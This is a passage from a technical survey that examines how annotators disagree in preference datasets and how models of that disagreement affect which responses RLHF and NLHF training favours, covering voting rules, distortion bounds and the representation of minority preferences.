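Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref's response pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

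These figures count against IC, at least for pairs of responses. Four annotators who chose by coin toss would fail to be unanimous on 87.5% of pairs. Leaving out slight preferences lowers the observed disagreement rate, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

Annotator disagreement rates do not favour any of the alternative models. In MultiPref, the four annotators were not unanimous on 39% of pairs. Taken at face value, that is the rate expected if each annotator had an 88% chance of choosing the better response, as under a Mallows model with φ = 0.13. An urn model with α = 1.3 gives the same rate, but the panel would split two against two on 12% of pairs, compared with 6% under the Mallows model.

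Even that difference disappears if φ can vary between prompts. An urn is equivalent to randomly drawing the share of the population that holds each ranking, then sampling annotators from that population. With two responses, the central ranking puts the more popular one first, and the size of its lead determines φ. Every urn model for two responses is therefore also a Mallows model in which φ varies between prompts, and the two models cannot be told apart however many annotators there are. Distinguishing repeated rankings from varying levels of noise requires at least three responses.

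The reasons for disagreement are more informative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
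| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Length or technical level could serve as the axis in a single-peaked model, since some annotators want more and others less. An annotator who misses a factual error fits the Mallows model, which treats rankings as mistaken versions of a correct order. An unclear request may instead split annotators into groups that read it differently. These different sources of disagreement suggest that different models suit different prompts. A single axis is also less likely to fit a set of responses that vary in length, format and technical level at once, because such responses can produce cycles, as the earlier example with two dimensions showed.

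Agreement in other studies varies widely. In *TaP* (2025), people compared two responses to each of 300 prompts, could report ties, and agreed almost 80% of the time. The paper compares this with a range of 60% to 75%. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports 94% agreement on ordinary prompts but 40% on prompts personalised for a particular user, where annotators judged for someone whose preferences they might not share. The 40% figure comes from a very small sample and has a margin of error of 43 points either way.

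*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 among nine annotators who rated 300 responses. Annotators can correlate this highly and still disagree about responses of similar quality if the full set varies enough in quality. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about how the same people would order several good answers to one prompt.

### Noise, lasting differences and ties

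Two responses may split annotators 50–50 because everyone chooses inconsistently, because half firmly prefer one response and half the other, or because nobody has a preference and the interface forces them to guess. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, however many are collected, assuming that undecided annotators choose either response with equal probability.

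Their remedy is to ask some annotators the same question twice and to let others decline to choose. For each annotator, take the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B, and let τ be the variance of this number across the population. Then

D(different people) − D(same person) = τ/2,

where D is the chance that two answers disagree. If two equal camps always choose consistently, different people disagree half the time, nobody contradicts their own earlier answer, and τ is 1. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are one half and τ is zero. An option to decline then shows how many people have no strict preference, which repeated forced choices cannot reveal.

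Complete rankings have the same ambiguity. The Mallows tally of 38, 19, 19, 10, 10 and 5 could come from people with settled rankings of their own, or from people who all share the central ranking and make new errors each time. The culture is the same in both cases, but only in the first do people have lasting differences of opinion. People with settled rankings give the same one when asked again, whereas people who make new errors repeat theirs only 24% of the time.

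Limited evidence from repeated judgments suggests that much of the measured disagreement arises because annotators are inconsistent in their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. That rate would result if people had an 80% chance of choosing the response they usually favoured, independently on each occasion. Two people with the same tendencies would then also agree 68% of the time, which is within the range *TaP* reports for comparisons. Agreement at that level therefore need not reflect lasting differences in taste, although ten people are too few to settle the matter.

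Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not express preferences. They cite survey research, which has long found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person scored two nearly identical items. In 20% of them, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, the rate was 36% for similar prompts.

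One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent scores for identical exchanges. They judged that 25 reflected no real attitude and 14 reflected an attitude formed on the spot. These counts cover only inconsistent scores, so they don't measure the share of all labels that reflect no real attitude.

Annotators can also give inconsistent scores but consistent rankings. An annotator who scores everything 20 points higher one day than the next still puts the responses in the same order. PluriHarms offers a better test, because some of its similar prompts differ in ways that should make one clearly more harmful. In 8% of judgments on these prompts, annotators rated the less harmful one as more harmful by over 15 points.

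Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that richer statistical models could absorb some of this noise, but they argue that the errors lean in one direction. The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern could arise automatically, because someone who gives nearly every prompt the top score is both severe and consistent. It is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

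Rankings from annotators who have no preference affect each model differently. Suppose 30% of annotators rank three responses at random and the rest follow a Mallows model with φ = 0.5. The best-fitting φ rises to about 0.63, so the random rankings look like a wider spread of opinion. In an urn model, random rankings reduce the exact repetition that keeps cycle rates low. If undecided annotators instead all take the common shortcut of favouring whichever response appears first, they submit identical rankings and look like a group with a shared preference, unless the interface shuffles the order.

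Single-peaked models are the most sensitive to violations of their assumptions. In the earlier calculation, three annotators who each gave rankings that didn't fit the axis 10% of the time produced a cycle in up to 27% of long lists.

Ties cause a different problem, since all the models assume strict rankings. Suppose all annotators agree that A and B are equally good and C is worse. If they have to rank all three, about half will submit A, B, C and half B, A, C, and none of the fitted models would reveal that they agree. An urn model would treat them as two camps, and a single-peaked model would fit their rankings perfectly. The best-fitting Mallows model has φ of about 0.26 and predicts that 15% of annotators rank A, C, B, which nobody does.

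In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges compared AI-generated research ideas. Two judges gave the same verdict in 44% of comparisons and preferred opposite sides in 10%. In the other 46%, they disagreed more mildly, with one judge seeing a tie and the other preferring a side. If judges who saw a tie had been forced to choose and had picked at random, opposite verdicts would have risen to at least 33%.

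Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice in *Hidden Consensus*. Twenty Malaysian participants judged whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses and was judged by three participants. For 79% of prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two participants. Chua and colleagues argue that the usual practice of keeping one winner discards answers that are valid from different cultural or practical points of view.

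More than one response had majority support for 79% of prompts, but this is weaker evidence of different points of view than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, regardless of the prompt or response, the figure would have been about 80%. The result does show that people often accept several answers, which matters for any model built on strict rankings. The claim about different points of view has to rest on the participants' written reasons.

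How much disagreement matters also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the developers' own standards, those who provide evidence about facts or public opinion, and those who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. High agreement is a sensible test of quality when annotators apply the developers' standards or judge facts, but not when they are a representative sample of people who want different things. A Mallows centre is easiest to defend as a target when agreement is a sensible test, because departures from the centre can then count as errors.

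### Reward models that assume a culture

Several training methods build in one of these models, but their results are only indirect evidence about annotators. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) modifies *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, which has no separate parameter for how divisive a prompt is. MallowsPO gives each prompt its own dispersion φ and, in one version, multiplies the difference in reward between two responses by −2 ln φ. At φ ≈ 0.61 this factor is 1 and the method is the same as DPO. As φ approaches 1, the factor falls to zero and the comparison hardly affects training.

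One version measures the distance between rankings by the squared differences in each response's position. Another uses swap distance and replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with the Mallows formula for two responses several places apart.

In both versions, Chen, Zhao and colleagues estimate φ from the entropy of the language model's predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word, rather than from disagreement between annotators. A question with one short answer, such as what the capital of Kentucky is, gets a low dispersion. Entropy is a convenient substitute, but it can be high when an answer could be worded many ways, even if everyone agrees on its quality, and low for a request that divides people. The researchers checked their estimate against simulated Mallows rankings, not panels of annotators.

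With GPT-4 as judge, MallowsPO's responses beat DPO's in 51% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and settings. In a larger test on Llama 3, where a reward model supplied the training preferences, MallowsPO's length-corrected win rate was 43.1%, compared with 42.6% for DPO. These results suggest that the weighting can help training, but they do not show that the Mallows model predicts held-out human choices better. Chen, Zhao and colleagues leave open why the method works.

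Zhang, Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that disagreement varies predictably. They found that standard reward models clearly favoured one response even when annotators had diverged, whether the models were trained on majority labels or on every individual label. They then trained models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. These models were better at distinguishing diverging pairs from pairs with high agreement, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This supports letting φ vary between prompts, but it does not favour the Mallows model in particular, because annotators compared only two responses at a time.

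Ideal-point models come closest to single-peaked rankings. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) places responses and annotators in a space learned from a language model's internal representations, and assumes that people prefer responses closer to their own ideal point. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that the whole population shares, so a new annotator needs to provide only enough comparisons to estimate the weights.

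In one dimension, preferring closer responses always gives single-peaked rankings, but this isn't guaranteed in PAL's space, which has many dimensions. It also depends on how closeness is measured. One version of PAL compares directions instead of distances, and *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which reimplements the method, multiplies the coordinates of the response and the ideal point. In one dimension, with no limit on the coordinates, this product keeps growing towards one end of the line. Every annotator then prefers an extreme response, so if the line represents length, nobody can prefer a medium-length response.

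Chen, Rege and colleagues added a small network to an existing model and report accuracy competitive with strong baselines on a dataset of summaries. This is more a gain in efficiency than evidence for ideal points. They suggest that differences between people don't show up in existing datasets because annotators had to follow rigid instructions. If so, such data cannot fairly test a model designed to capture those differences.

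A third approach divides annotators into types, each with its own reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not itself a Bradley–Terry model, so no single reward can reproduce its choices in general. They give an example with three equally common types who judge short, medium and long summaries:

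| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No type ranks medium last, so the underlying preferences are single-peaked. But the pairwise choices are almost the same as under IC, with medium beating each of the other two 50.3% of the time and short and long tying. If annotators gave complete rankings under the Luce model with these rewards, about 22% would put medium last, compared with 33% under IC. A hundred complete rankings would therefore give some evidence of single-peakedness, but a hundred anonymous comparisons of each pair would not.

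Anonymous choices don't contain enough information to identify annotators' types. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second comparison by the same person allows a partial correction to DPO. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue for richer feedback than a choice between two responses. Their algorithm alternates between guessing each annotator's type and fitting a policy to each type.

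A mixture model can predict held-out choices better even if annotators do not form distinct groups. Several annotator types spaced along a line can approximate a continuous range of opinion, and a type that answers at random can account for careless labels.

### Language models' own choices

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a result that resembles evidence for camps among annotators, but it concerns the preferences of language models, not people. Chawla, Thompson and Young asked seven models to choose between all pairs of 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They repeated each comparison with different wordings, labels and orders of presentation.

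The models' choices contained more circularity than any single ranking with independent noise could explain. The test is for a pattern in which B beats C easily and C beats A, but B beats A by less than it beats C. As shown earlier, a Mallows model with one centre rules out this pattern. A mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one, with the largest gains on half-lives and the accident dilemmas.

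These groups of choices may reflect mistakes rather than different values. When ranking cities by population, one model placed Denver third in some components and forty-first in the main one, which Chawla and colleagues interpret as consistent confusion about a fact. When mixtures are fitted to people's choices, the components may also reflect different mistakes.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human answers to the accident dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, represented a preference for protecting children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, represented a preference for protecting high-status people such as doctors and executives. This suggests that people can divide into camps on a moral question with sharply opposed answers. No one has tested whether such camps exist among people who compare two explanations of the same concept, or four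 replies to a request for travel advice.

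## What each model changes for RLHF and NLHF policies

Cycles and majority winners affect which responses a trained model gives. If training reaches its optimum and the penalty for moving away from the original model is negligible, RLHF and NLHF each follow a known voting rule, and the culture determines how often the two rules disagree.

### The two voting rules

RLHF follows the Borda rule. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards rank the responses by Borda score, and the policy always gives the response with the highest score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

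They prove that NLHF follows a different rule, *maximal lotteries*, which dates from the 1960s. A lottery here is a set of probabilities, one for each response. Let Mᵢⱼ be the number of annotators who prefer response i to response j, minus the number who prefer j to i. A lottery p is maximal if

Σ pᵢqⱼMᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every lottery q,

which means that no other lottery beats it on average. Without ties, a maximal lottery puts all its probability on the majority winner if there is one, and otherwise divides it among at least three responses. When three responses form a cycle, each gets a probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two, so equal margins give 1/3 each.

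Liu and colleagues prove that RLHF and NLHF give the same response if a single Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators' preferences exactly. Under the other preference models, there is no general guarantee that they do.

### One central ranking or two opposed camps

In a Mallows population with one central ranking and φ below 1, RLHF and NLHF both choose the top response of that ranking once the panel is large enough. A majority prefers that response to each alternative, and it also has the best average rank, so NLHF is no longer more diverse than RLHF.

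Under the Mallows model, NLHF can still randomize when a small panel ranks a long list and the normalized dispersion is fixed, because there is then usually no majority winner. But the annotators share one central ranking, so the randomization comes from sampling error that a large enough panel would remove.

A population with two camps has a real minority, but neither RLHF nor NLHF gives that minority the answer it prefers. Suppose 60% of the population follows a Mallows model centred on the ranking A, B, C and 40% follows one centred on C, B, A, with φ = 0.5 in both. The population prefers A to B by 53% to 47% and A to C by 55% to 45%, and A has the best average rank. With a large panel, both methods always give A, although 57% of the smaller camp rank it last and only 40% of the whole population rank it first.

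*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if two groups prefer different responses and one group is very slightly larger, RLHF and NLHF both give that group's response every time. A tiny shift in the population can therefore reverse the policy completely.

A non-negligible penalty makes the result less extreme. Suppose the original model gives two responses equally often and 60% of annotators prefer the first. With a penalty weight of 1, RLHF gives the first response 60% of the time, but with a weight of 0.1 it does so 98% of the time. How often the policy gives the minority's preferred response therefore depends on the penalty weight as well as the minority's size.

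### A majority that repeats one ranking

If more than half of an urn panel holds the same ranking, NLHF always gives that block's favourite. RLHF also settles on one response, the Borda winner, but this is often a different one. Suppose 60% of annotators hold one ranking of 100 responses and 40% hold another, unrelated one. The majority's favourite could be anywhere in the minority's ranking, while the Borda winner is usually near the top of both. By a rough calculation, the Borda winner is the majority's favourite only about one time in six.

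The minority's own favourite never appears under NLHF and rarely does under RLHF. But RLHF is still likely to give the minority a response it ranks highly, unlike in the case of two opposed camps. When no ranking has a majority and the list of responses is long, NLHF almost always randomizes, while RLHF still gives a single response.

### Five annotators on one axis

Single-peaked rankings guarantee a majority winner for any odd panel, so NLHF always gives the median annotator's favourite. RLHF may give something else, even though there are no cycles. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with five annotators and three responses:

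| Annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | y1 | y2 | y3 |
| 3 | y3 | y1 | y2 |

Nobody ranks y1 last, so the rankings are single-peaked on the axis y2, y1, y3. Two voters favour y1 and three favour y3, so y3 is the median favourite along this axis. It beats each of the other two by three votes to two. But the Borda scores, with two points for a first place and one for a second, are 7 for y1, 6 for y3 and 2 for y2. RLHF therefore always gives y1, which has the best average rank.

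The fitted rewards predict that about 58% of annotators prefer y1 to y3, but 60% actually prefer y3. A reward that ranks y3 first, y1 second and y2 third agrees with every majority, but the standard fitting procedure does not produce one.

The outcome depends on y2, although all five annotators prefer y1 to it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the same example with colours and note that the majority's favourite would win without the colour corresponding to y2. The outcome also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compared y1 with y3 more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, y3 would get the highest reward.

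In another example from Shirali and colleagues, with two types of annotators, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses how DPO ranks the other two. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar point about majority cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If annotators compare only the first two pairs, A gets the highest reward.

More annotators would not help if the wider population has the same 60–40 split. But under Walsh's and Conitzer's samplers, both methods settle on the middle response when the panel is large.

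Even when RLHF and NLHF agree, the result may not maximize average satisfaction. In the earlier example of short, medium and long summaries, both methods choose medium because it narrowly beats each alternative. But its average reward across the three types is 1, compared with 4/3 for short and 4/3 for long. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion".

### When training follows the majority

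RLHF can fail to choose a majority winner in theory, yet it works well in practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to most datasets containing only one person's judgment of each pair. If the data cover every pair once, a response's Borda score is the number of rivals it beats. A response that beats them all has the highest possible score, so it gets the highest reward.

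For datasets with several judgments per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose fitting the reward to the majority preference on each pair instead of the individual votes. RLHF then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the example with five annotators, y3 beats both other responses and y1 beats y2, so RLHF would output y3.

The result for single judgments applies to the recorded choices, which can differ from the population's majorities. If the population is divided like the five annotators and a different randomly chosen person judges each of the three pairs, the recorded winner is y1 40% of the time and y3 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the recorded choices form a cycle, even though everyone's ranking fits the same axis. Collecting complete rankings from an odd number of these people would rule out such cycles.

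*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another way to fit a reward, using a linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints). Every solution ranks a majority winner first if there is one, and agrees with every pairwise majority if the majorities form no cycle. The failure in the five-annotator example therefore comes from the standard fitting method rather than from the use of rewards.

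NLHF follows majorities under much weaker conditions. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the usual payoff, which is the share t of people who prefer one response to another, with a function Ψ(t). They prove that the policy always gives the majority winner, when there is one, exactly if

- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, and
- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2.

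A preference model can misestimate the size of every majority, as long as it correctly predicts which response each majority prefers. This prediction is easy when majorities are large, but hard in long lists under the Mallows model with normalized dispersion fixed, because neighbouring responses are almost tied.

If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, keeping the policy within the Smith set (the smallest group whose members beat everything outside it) also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this symmetry.

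### Guarantees for any mix of preferences

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) does not assume a culture. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and these utilities can vary across the population in any way. People may form camps, for example, or differ along a shared axis. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

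In place of a culture, they assume that each person compares responses according to an individual Bradley–Terry model, with rewards equal to β times the utilities. The parameter β measures how consistently people choose what they value more. With unlimited data, the distortion of NLHF is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

No method can guarantee less if each person makes only one comparison. For RLHF without a penalty, they prove an upper bound equal to the square of this number:

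| β | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | NLHF | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice that of NLHF. If the policy must also stay close to the original model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs, while NLHF's guarantee stays the same.

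The NLHF policy wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any allowed rival, including the one with the highest average utility. Win rates under the Bradley–Terry formula lie between two linear functions of the average utilities, so a policy that wins at least half its comparisons cannot have a much lower average utility than its rival.

Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons can hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, while everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.01 from every other response. At β = 5, every pair is almost exactly tied, yet A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response. No method can identify A from single comparisons by anonymous people.

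The guarantee disappears if people never contradict their own rankings, because this corresponds to infinite β and the bound grows without limit as β does. The bound is therefore least useful for populations with fixed rankings, such as the groups of people with identical rankings in the urn model.

Maximizing average utility can also leave a minority with zero utility. If 60% of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other 40% get the reverse, NLHF always chooses A. This achieves the highest possible average, 0.6, so NLHF has no distortion in this case, but the 40% get zero utility.

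### Does randomizing represent minorities?

Liu and colleagues say that NLHF's mixed policies preserve minority preferences. They argue that a model which always gives one response, even a popular one, suppresses other views, especially when the prompt asks for an opinion. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that when annotators' preferences form a symmetric cycle over three responses, the annotators have no consensus, so a uniform mixture reflects their views better than any one response. RLHF would probably favour one of the three because of small accidents in training.

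The argument works well for the cyclic profile of three annotators. Each response is one person's favourite, and each gets a probability of 1/3. But this match depends on the symmetry of the example. The earlier four-response cycle, in which NLHF never gives one of the responses, can come from these rankings:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | A | B | C |
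| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | A | B | D |

D, the favourite of one annotator in three, is the only response that NLHF never gives. NLHF gives A with probability 1/3, even though A is nobody's favourite.

More support can even lower a response's probability under NLHF. Suppose 20% of a population ranks A, B, C, another 20% ranks B, A, C, 40% ranks C, A, B and 20% ranks B, C, A. Each majority in the cycle is 60–40, so NLHF gives each response a probability of one third. If the group that ranks B, A, C changes to A, B, C, A becomes the first choice of 40% instead of 20%, but its probability falls from 33% to 20%. C's probability rises to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind about C. C gains because it beats A, which now beats B by a larger majority.

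The probabilities also depend on the payoff. In the changed population, the policy returns C 63% of the time if the payoff is based on the log odds, and returns each response a third of the time if the payoff counts only which response won. All three payoffs keep the policy within the Smith set, so majority consistency alone does not determine how much probability each response should get.

Shi and colleagues are more cautious than Liu and colleagues, writing that such methods preserve diversity "at least partially". They consider it unwise to ignore the minority when 51% of people prefer one of two responses. Their stricter standard is *preference matching*, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its Bradley–Terry reward. If 51% of people preferred one of two responses, the policy would then choose that response 51% of the time. They prove that no smooth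 payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee that the preference-matching policy is the game's only solution.

Kim and colleagues define representation by people's favourite responses. *Random dictatorship* gives a randomly chosen annotator's favourite, so each response appears in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. This represents the minority in both the opposed camps and the urn, whereas NLHF does not. But pairwise data cannot determine these proportions. The three populations in the previous section have the same pairwise shares, yet B is the favourite of 29% under the Mallows model, 33% under the single-peaked model and 10% in the opposed camps. RLHF and NLHF would give A in all three.

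Pairwise data do limit the share of people who can have a given option as their favourite. Only 33% of people in these populations prefer B to A, and that includes everyone whose favourite is B, so B can be the favourite of at most 33%. Kim and colleagues use such limits to find which shares are consistent with the comparisons, then build a policy close to those shares. An adjustable setting moves the policy towards the majority winner.

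Whether proportionality is desirable depends on why annotators disagree. Under a Mallows model with three responses and φ = 0.5, 43% of annotators have a favourite other than the top response in the central ranking. If the central ranking is the correct order for a factual question, a proportional policy would reproduce these annotators' errors and give a worse answer 43% of the time. Proportionality also ignores everything below first place, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so the policy would never give a compromise response that everyone ranks second.

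A model could instead give different answers to different people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that NLHF's guarantee covers the population average but not individual subgroups. If two equally common types of people want opposite responses, any fixed policy has an average utility of 1/2, while giving each type its preferred response raises the average to 1. Randomizing within one policy doesn't help, because people still get the wrong response half the time on average.

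The method learns from one comparison per person and, with enough data, matches NLHF's distortion bound within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members share a favourite. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Developers must define the groups in advance and know each user's membership, both in training and in use. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the method can do no better than one policy for everyone.
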